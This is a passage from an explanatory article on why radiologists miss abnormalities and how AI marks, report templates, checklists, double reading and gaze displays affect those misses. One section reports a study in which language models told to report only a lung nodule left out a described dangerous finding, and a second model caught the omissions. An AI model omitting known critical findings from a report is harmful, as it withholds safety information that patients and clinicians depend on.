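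The average effect of AI support isn't always favourable. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another experiment with an unusually high share of cancers, AI support reduced sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly passed) by 28%, and cut the time for a double reading from 21 seconds to 13. The study counted only the time until the radiologist flagged or passed the case, which may be why the readings were so short. The drop in both cancers found and false alarms suggests that readers used a more conservative criterion, as in Taib's experiment.

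### One radiologist and 24 unmarked nodules

The difference between average and individual results is clearest in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), a small study of chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 X-rays, 120 of which contained a single nodule or mass. The researchers drew boxes on the images and presented the boxes as the output of an AI with 80% sensitivity. They boxed 96 of the 120 lesions correctly and left 24 unmarked, 12 of them on X-rays that had a false box elsewhere.

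Matsumoto and colleagues report percentages for all 120 lesions and for the 96 marked ones. Subtracting one from the other gives each radiologist's results for the 24 unmarked lesions.

| Lesions found | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 marked lesions, no boxes shown | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| 96 marked lesions, boxes shown | 80 | 95 | 82 |
| 24 unmarked lesions, no boxes shown | 14 | 16 | 11 |
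| 24 unmarked lesions, boxes shown | 17 | 2 | 13 |

With the boxes, Radiologist 2 found 16 more marked lesions but missed 14 unmarked ones they had found without the boxes, so their total barely changed, from 95 to 97 of the 120 lesions. The other two radiologists improved slightly even on the unmarked lesions. Chance is unlikely to explain Radiologist 2's losses, since all 14 changes on unmarked lesions were for the worse, but one radiologist out of three is little evidence of how common such reliance on the boxes is.

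Radiologist 2 was also the fastest, with a median of 5.2 seconds on X-rays with a correctly marked lesion, compared with 14.6 and 13.2 seconds for the others. Someone who reads that quickly may depend more on the boxes. But without the boxes, Radiologist 2 was also fast and found more lesions than either colleague, so speed alone was not the problem.

### Conflicting results on gaze

On the correctly marked X-rays, radiologists in Matsumoto's study looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes than without them. They also looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer, spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray overall, and viewed 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Gommers and colleagues had also found that readers looked at the lesion for longer, but their readers viewed less of the image and did not reach the lesion sooner.

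Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect of AI marks depends on the type of image and the task, but there are simpler possible explanations. Their radiologists always read with the boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so the longer readings with boxes may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the images and equipment. The two groups also defined coverage differently. Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lung that the gaze path crossed, with a margin of about 1.1°, so even a quick sweep counted as coverage, whereas Gommers and colleagues counted only the area around each fixation. A radiologist who looked back and forth between a box and the rest of the lung would score higher on the first measure without necessarily having examined more tissue.

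Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, tested an AI that fills in the report and puts no marks on the image. Eight people, from medical students to fifth-year radiology residents, read 35 chest X-rays from intensive care three times, once writing freely, once filling in a template, and once correcting a template that the AI had filled in. Their agreement with a panel of experts was 0.58, 0.60 and 0.71 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.81.

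The four less experienced people spent an average of 28.4 seconds looking at the X-ray when they wrote freely, 16.5 with the empty template and 8.8 with the template prefilled by the AI. The four more experienced people spent 8.1, 6.1 and 6.5 seconds, and these differences could be due to chance. Everyone used the three methods in the same order on the same 35 X-rays, so they had already read each image twice when they saw the AI's suggestions. Khoobi and colleagues argue that recall mattered little, because accuracy did not improve between the first two sessions. But people can get faster at familiar images without getting more accurate, so recall could have shortened viewing times even if it did not affect accuracy.

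The template covered heart size and a few common lung problems, but had no space for bones, soft tissue or a collapsed lung. With either version of it, people tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. The template itself may therefore have narrowed their search before the AI added anything. Khoobi and colleagues didn't test whether people missed abnormalities in the areas they looked at less.

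In another chest X-ray experiment, AI also affected beginners' gaze more than experts'. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, compared six residents with six chest specialists before, during and after they used a commercial AI. They divided each X-ray into a grid of 49 squares, recorded the order in which each reader looked at them, and counted how many changes would turn one sequence into another. For example, turning A-B-C-D into A-B-E-D takes one change out of four, a distance of 0.25. Residents' sequences became less alike with the AI and stayed that way after it was removed, while specialists' sequences did not change significantly.

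Less similar search sequences don't necessarily mean worse searching, because the AI marks different places on different X-rays and anyone who looks at the marks first will follow a different route each time. This doesn't explain why the change lasted after the AI was removed, which makes the lasting change more worrying for training. With only six people in each group, the specialists' results are also compatible with a modest effect.

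The readers in Taib's study had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more of the cancers that the AI had missed. A steady gaze pattern evidently doesn't guarantee independent judgement. None of these chest X-ray studies reports whether readers looked at an unmarked abnormality before missing it.

### Wrong suggestions

A wrong AI reading can mislead a radiologist who has found the abnormality and only has to classify it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

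Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions raised the higher figures. Unaided radiologists would probably have scored in between. The experiment is good evidence that a suggestion can change a judgement, but it doesn't show that anyone failed to see a lesion.

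False marks can also lead readers to report abnormalities that aren't there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on scans where the AI had marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Taib's experienced readers made fewer false alarms when they saw false marks, so experience seems to help people reject them, though noticing an abnormality that the AI failed to mark may be a different skill.

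In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision when a wrong first opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person. This suggests that people distrust AI more than they distrust colleagues, but the difference may have more to do with the types of error than with whom the second readers trusted. The AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, so radiologists could dismiss more of its errors by looking at the marked spot.

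### Abnormalities outside the AI's scope

Radiologists often need to find things that their AI cannot. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* lists an enlarged heart, a hiatal hernia and material left from surgery among the findings that the software it evaluated was not trained to detect. In Imaging Technology News (2020), Trafton Drew warned that AI would not necessarily solve inattentional blindness, because it is limited by its training and programming.

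The ideal experiment would compare how often radiologists with and without an AI that detects lung nodules miss an unexpected abnormality of another kind in the last scan. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but two older ones each come close in a different way.

In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007), sixteen people read 57 chest X-rays, half of which contained real abnormalities. They read each X-ray twice, once with an artificial nodule added and once without. The computer aid always marked the added nodule and never marked anything else.

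The marks helped readers find the nodules but not the other abnormalities. Readers reported 49 nodules on average, compared with 43 in an earlier experiment without marks. The area under the curve for other abnormalities was 0.68 without an added nodule and 0.65 with one, so satisfaction of search persisted. Readers also seemed to require more evidence before reporting other abnormalities than in the earlier experiments (p = .052), which Berbaum and colleagues think may indicate that the readers searched less for them.

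The drop from 0.68 to 0.65 compares X-rays with and without a marked nodule, so it doesn't measure the effect of the marks. Only the comparison with earlier experiments does, and it showed no significant difference in the size of satisfaction of search (p = .52). Readers knew that other abnormalities might be present and that they should report them, so their misses were not inattentional blindness. Satisfaction of search may also have changed since then. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and Krupinski found that added nodules no longer reduced accuracy for other abnormalities, though they still made readers reluctant to report those abnormalities.

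The other experiment used truly unexpected findings, but with surgeons and no AI. Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, asked 32 surgeons and trainees to guide an endoscope to a target in a cadaver. Fifteen of them, chosen at random, saw the contours of the anatomy drawn over the video. The researchers had placed a screw and signs of a critical complication near the target.

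| | Ordinary video (17) | Video with contours (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the complication | 7 | 0 |
| Noticed the screw | 7 | 1 |
| Noticed at least one | 12 | 1 |
| Median distance from the target | 4.13 mm | 2.10 mm |

The display made people more accurate at their task and much less likely to notice anything else. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than most of the AI studies provide. The figures imply that only two of the 17 people with ordinary video noticed both findings (7 + 7 − 12), so noticing one did not obviously prompt them to look for the other.

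Contours drawn over a video add clutter where people are looking, which may have hidden the findings in a way that a box around a nodule would not. The result may also depend on the display. In a later randomised experiment with a video of a kidney operation, overlays made no significant difference to how many people noticed a stray swab or suture.

The claim that AI makes radiologists more likely to overlook something outside its scope is therefore an inference from the breast mass that 66% of radiologists missed while marking nodules, the findings on surgeons, and the reduced coverage that Gommers and colleagues measured. AI could also have the opposite effect. Simons and Chabris found that a harder counting task made people more likely to miss the gorilla, so an AI that makes finding nodules easier could leave radiologists with more attention to spare. Which effect is larger may depend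 on whether radiologists use the time they save to look at the rest of the scan or to move on to the next patient.

Finding out whether AI changes how often radiologists miss an abnormality would take a large experiment, with one critical trial per radiologist. If 66% miss the abnormality without AI and 80% miss it with AI, researchers would need about 160 radiologists in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

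### AI models that leave findings out

An AI given narrow instructions may also omit a finding it could have reported. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When he asked four general-purpose models to report all significant findings, they mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When he told them to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the dangerous finding in any scenario.

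Shin also pasted a star or a translucent disc onto 12 chest images and asked the models to count the ribs. The two GPT models never mentioned the objects, and the two Claude models mentioned the star about half the time. When he asked the models to describe everything visible in the image, all four mentioned the star in 79 to 96% of cases.

More capable models did not reliably do better. On 24 of the text scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the danger under either narrow instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it 83 to 96% of the time. Newer models have superseded all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but they show that models can differ greatly in how often they omit such findings. Shin suggests that developers may differ in how they train their models to weigh instructions against safety, but he did not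 test this.

Shin calls the omissions an analogue of inattentional blindness but says that the mechanism is probably different. He answers the objection that the models were simply following instructions by arguing that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction. But people who miss the gorilla deny having seen it when asked, whereas the scenarios described the danger in words, and a model that omitted it could presumably have named it if asked directly. Its behaviour is closer to that of a radiologist who sees an extra rib and leaves it out of the report. The image tests are a better analogy, although the models' answers to the open question showed that they could usually detect the object there too.

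Shin then gave each narrow report and the original description to a second model, with an open-ended instruction to flag any critical finding the report had left out. The model flagged all 24 omitted findings. It also raised three false alerts on 24 matched scenarios without a second danger (12.5%, 95% interval about 4% to 31%). In practice most alerts would be false. If one scan in 100 contained such a danger, 1,000 scans would produce about ten real alerts and 124 false ones.

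A radiologist checking a narrow report has less help than Shin's second model, which was explicitly told to look for omissions. The report lists a nodule for her to confirm, but nothing in it points to the collapsed lung. If the results of experiments on human attention apply here, she is most likely to miss what the AI left out, and would therefore be a less reliable check on the AI than her accuracy when working alone suggests.

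Taib's figures show how large the difference can be when the AI and the reader are looking for the same targets. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The median reader, working unaided, caught ten of those 14, so the AI and the reader would both have missed only four. When the readers saw the AI's output first, both missed eight or nine.

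## Trials of ways to reduce such misses

*Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review of errors in mammography, advises radiologists to follow a consistent search pattern, use checklists and have a second person or an AI read each case. These remedies address different causes of misses. A checklist gives radiologists more to look for, and a search pattern is meant to make them look at more of the image. A second reader may catch an abnormality that the first overlooked by chance. The trials support some of this advice much better than the rest.

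### Checklists

A checklist can prompt readers to look for a finding they would not otherwise expect. Only 3% of radiologists missed a breast mass when it was on their checklist, compared with 66% of those whom Williams and colleagues had asked to look only for nodules. But the checklist had six entries, and a chest scan can show far more kinds of abnormality.

Nartker and colleagues tried a checklist and two milder remedies on the hybrid search task, in which people without medical training look for memorised pictures and for whole categories, such as furniture. Each version had 11 or 12 participants.

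| Change to the task | Categorical targets missed |
|---|---|
| Reminders: every tenth display or so had one object marked, often a categorical target | 30% |
| The same reminders, with one picture and one category to remember | 26% |
| Separate questions about the pictures and the categories | 35% |
| A yes or no for each of the six targets | 18% |

The reminders made no difference compared with blocks of trials without them, so people had not simply forgotten the categories. The separate questions failed because people did not search again properly. They took a little over two seconds to answer the question about pictures, then only about one second to answer the one about categories.

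The checklist appeared to work, but categorical targets were also more common in that experiment (18% of displays instead of 10%), and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The 2017 experiment with the same mix of displays and no checklist is a fairer comparison. If people in that experiment found each target independently, they should have found both of two categorical targets 42% of the time, which implies that they found about 65% of such targets (√0.42) and missed 35%. The drop to an 18% miss rate with the checklist therefore looks real.

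The checklist was slower, however, taking about 8.5 seconds per display compared with a little over three for the two questions. Each extra entry added about 0.87 seconds, so a list of 50 findings would add about 43 seconds even for these simple displays. Nartker and colleagues expect clinicians to rebel against having to answer a question about every possible incidental finding.

Experiments with real X-rays are less encouraging. Kevin Berbaum's group had noticed that satisfaction of search (SOS) disappeared when readers described their search aloud, and wondered whether those readers had been making up their own checklists. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) gave 20 readers a formal checklist. SOS was again absent, but the area under the curve was only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers who had described their search.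 The researchers advised against the checklist and suggested that it had interfered with readers' own routines.

Another possibility is that talking helped and the checklist did nothing. The group's later experiment with a computer aid also used 57 chest X-rays. In that experiment, readers without a checklist scored 0.68 when there was no added nodule.

Readers in the 2006 experiment also had to look away from the image to use the list. To avoid this, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) had 20 radiologists go through a checklist aloud (*The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*). Adding a nodule to the X-ray still made the radiologists much more reluctant to report other abnormalities.

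Students may benefit more, because they have no routine to disrupt. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, Kok, Abed and Robben (2017) randomly assigned 40 students to read 18 chest X-rays with or without a checklist. On the 13 X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and those without it found 41.9% (p = .04). The groups did not differ significantly on the three X-rays with a single abnormality. The test included only two normal X-rays, too few to show whether the checklist caused false alarms.

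All the students had just attended a lecture on the kinds of disease in the test, so this experiment doesn't show that a checklist helps with anything unexpected. Seven of the 20 students who used the checklist thought it was incomplete, and some worried that the gaps could mislead them. Someone prompted to look for rib fractures, for example, might forget other diseases of the ribs. The people who used Khoobi's report template did tend to look less at areas it left out.

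Building the checklist into the report template also "failed dismally" at two residency programmes in New York, according to AuntMinnie's *Checklist structured reporting macros don't benefit radiology residents*. The programmes compared missed findings on facial CT scans before and after introducing the template.

### Searching in a fixed order

Radiology textbooks tell students to inspect the anatomy in a fixed order, on the theory that they will then look at the whole image and miss less. Looking at more of the image can, at best, prevent search errors, not recognition or decision errors.

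In *Systematic viewing in radiology*, Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) tested the theory on 75 second-year medical students. They randomly assigned each student to one of three kinds of training, all with a video of about 30 minutes and five practice X-rays. The students then searched 22 X-rays containing 54 abnormalities.

| Students learned to look at | Share of image covered | Abnormalities found | Time before first looking at an abnormality |
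|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever attracted their attention | 59.7% | 47% | 6.7 s |
| Every square of an imaginary 3 × 3 grid | 66.7% | 39% | 10.6 s |
| The anatomy in a fixed order | 64.6% | 45% | 12.0 s |

Students who used the grid covered more of the image than those who looked wherever they liked, but found fewer abnormalities. Those who learned the fixed order did no better than those who learned no order. Across all students, coverage was barely related to the share of abnormalities found (r = 0.13).

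The training hardly changed the order in which students searched, though, so a well-practised routine could still help. On a scale like the one in Belde's study, where 0 means identical sequences, the average distance between a student's searches was 0.87 after training in a fixed order and 0.89 after the other two kinds.

A separate experiment by the same group gives some reason to doubt that systematic viewing would help by making readers look at more of the image. Radiologists searched normal X-rays in a more consistent order than students did but looked at less of each image (49.6% compared with 62.9%). Kok and colleagues suggest that students use a system to check their diagnosis after an initial look, an approach that has improved the reading of heart recordings.

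### A second reader

A second reading will probably catch an abnormality that was missed by chance, but it may fail in the same way if something about the image caused the miss. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, call these two kinds of miss stochastic and deterministic errors. They measured the proportion of each by showing people the same displays twice, scattered among hundreds of others.

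In one condition, 21 people looked for a T among distorted Ls, with 18 letters on the screen and no time limit. They missed 41% of the Ts the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times. The chance of missing a T on its second appearance was therefore

after missing it the first time: 0.20 / 0.41 ≈ 49%

after finding it the first time: (0.36 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 27%

People who had missed a T missed it again about half the time. Part of the gap between 49% and 27% arises because people who are worse at the task miss more targets overall. Wolfe and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each person's repeated misses with that person's error rates. They estimated that between 70% and 89% of errors were stochastic, depending on the condition.

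This is a good argument for looking twice, at least when the target is a letter that people know to look for. It may not apply to faint abnormalities, since Li and colleagues found more repeated misses with faint letters. It is even less likely to apply to unexpected abnormalities, because two radiologists with the same task have similar expectations.

An example shows how much this matters. If two readers each miss 30% of findings independently, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Now suppose that a fifth of the findings are of a kind that neither reader expects, and that each reader misses 90% of those and 15% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but the share that both miss is

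0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.18

This is twice as many, and nearly all of them are unexpected findings.

The experiments with unexpected objects give an estimate of how often two radiologists would both miss the same object. Of the 50 radiologists searching for nodules, 33 missed the breast mass, so the chance that two picked at random would both have missed it is 33/50 × 32/49, or 43%. For the gorilla, which 20 of 24 missed, the chance is 20/24 × 19/23, or 69%. A second reader with the same instructions would have caught some of these misses, but most would have remained.

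Hults and colleagues suggest adding a review by people with different expectations or a different task, for whom the finding would be relevant or at least less surprising. They do not report a trial of this, but the example above shows why it could work. Suppose the second reader misses only 15% of the findings that the first doesn't expect, but 40% of the rest. This reader is worse overall, missing 35%, yet the share that both miss falls to

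0.2 × 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.075

or 7.5%. Shin's second model, which had an open-ended instruction to look for omissions, is an automated version of the same idea.

The main drawback of double reading is the time it takes radiologists. It is common in Europe, where it clearly reduces misses, but not in the United States. Wolfe and colleagues point out that it takes twice as long as single reading and that the absolute benefit is small, because experts miss few clearly visible cancers. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites disagreement rates of 1 to 3% among radiologists on an everyday mix of cases, so at least 970 of every 1,000 second readings would change nothing. Double reading can also increase false alarms. If each reader independently flags 5% of healthy cases by mistake, and a flag from either is enough for a recall, the pair will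 recall almost 10% of healthy cases.

An AI could do the second reading more cheaply, and it might make different mistakes. But the radiologist should read the case before seeing the AI's marks. In Taib's study, the readers saw the marks from the start and missed many cancers they had found unaided.

### Showing radiologists where they looked

Radiologists often look for a long time at nodules they don't report, so researchers tried to reduce these decision errors by showing them where their gaze had lingered and letting them reconsider. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a 2021 review, reports that in early work by Kundel's group, performance improved by 16% when radiologists took a second look with this help. However, most of the marked places would be healthy.

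Showing people everywhere they have looked, to reveal the areas they missed, has mostly failed to improve their performance. Kok, Niehorster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of gaze display in *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students’ self-monitoring and learning*. After each of 16 practice X-rays, 26 students saw every area they had looked at for at least a tenth of a second, 26 saw only the areas they had looked at for at least a second, and 26 saw no display. Neither kind of display improved the students' ability to detect nodules on ten further X-rays, which they read without displays.

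This is compatible with the early result, because Kok and colleagues tested what students had learned, not whether the display helped while they could see it. The students also got no feedback on which of their answers were right, and a beginner who sees that she looked at a spot for two seconds still has to know what a nodule looks like to judge whether the spot is one.

In *Collaborative Integration of AI and Human Expertise*, Awasthi, Le and colleagues (2025) present CoRaX (Collaborative Radiology Expert), an AI system designed to supply that knowledge after a radiologist has finished reading a chest X-ray. One part of the system reduces her report to a list of standard findings, and an image classifier adds any it detects that she left out. Another part uses a recording of her gaze to estimate when she was looking at each missing finding. CoRaX then shows her the area she was looking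 at during that time and names the finding.

CoRaX marks areas based on the reader's own gaze, so it is poorly suited to search errors, in which the reader never looks at the abnormality. It might correctly name the abnormality, but it could not mark the right spot. Awasthi and colleagues say they built it for recognition and decision errors. It covers five abnormalities, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, so it would not flag a breast mass.

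Awasthi and colleagues evaluated CoRaX on recordings from public datasets, without live radiologists. To create misses, they picked 93 of the 332 findings in the reports for 271 X-rays at random and either deleted each one or changed it to a negative finding. CoRaX restored 71 of the 93 (76%, 95% interval 45% to 100%). The abstract gives the share of errors corrected as 21%, but that is 71 of all 332 findings, including those nobody had altered. In a second test, on findings that had been labelled uncertain, CoRaX restored 115 of 146 (79%).

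The radiologists had reported the deleted findings, so they had noticed each abnormality and were dictating a description of it when their gaze was recorded. This could make the abnormality much easier to locate from their gaze than from the gaze of someone who missed it.

The test also had far more misses than ordinary practice. CoRaX made 71 correct referrals and nine false ones, so 89% were correct. The nine false referrals came from 271 X-rays, a rate of about 33 per 1,000. If radiologists missed 30 findings per 1,000 X-rays, all of kinds that CoRaX covers, then at the same rates it would catch about 23 of them, and more than half of its referrals would be false. A similar system described in *Beyond the First Read* (2025), which works from the radiologist's marks on the image, detected 78% of simulated misses, but 56% of its flags were false even in testing.

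RSNA's *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography* reports that radiologists accepted almost 86% of CoRaX's referrals. But the figure is the share of 280 simulated interactions in which the system scored above zero, and in 200 of those it made no referral. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2024), counted every correct referral as accepted. RSNA's article acknowledges that the system still needs testing with radiologists in practice.

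### Training and warnings

A warning can help people notice the thing it describes, as it seems to have done for the chiropractic students who had heard of Drew's gorilla. But knowing about a gorilla is little help to a radiologist who needs to notice a breast mass. General warnings are less reliable, and some of Ward and Scholl's participants missed a new event despite being given one.

A warning also takes up some attention, so it could make radiologists worse at their main task. Hults and colleagues note that the benefits of training tend to be limited to the task and materials people practised with.

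Attempts to counter the prevalence effect have had mixed results. Nartker and colleagues cite an experiment that tried, with limited success, to make people readier to report rare targets. Even if this worked, it would add false alarms. Cueing has worked better. A red box around an object reduced misses of both rare and common letters, and cues have also helped in searches of mammograms. But a person or program must first locate what to box, which again raises the problem of readers relying on an AI's marks.

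### Remedies for findings nobody expects

Nearly all of these trials used targets that people knew might appear, as in the checklist and fixed-order experiments, the repeated letter searches and the gaze displays. Similarly, CoRaX can flag only findings on its own list. The results are evidence about looked-but-failed-to-see errors in general, but they don't show that any of these methods prevents inattentional blindness.

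The nearest thing to a successful trial on an unexpected finding is Williams and colleagues' list, which worked by naming the breast mass.

Some clinicians told Nartker and colleagues that they look at an image with no particular question in mind before reading why the patient was sent for the scan. This habit would not require anyone to name the finding in advance. The researchers propose trying it in the laboratory by having people search for the categories before they learn which specific picture to look for. They think it would suit general radiology better than lung cancer screening, where the radiologist looks for the same thing all day.
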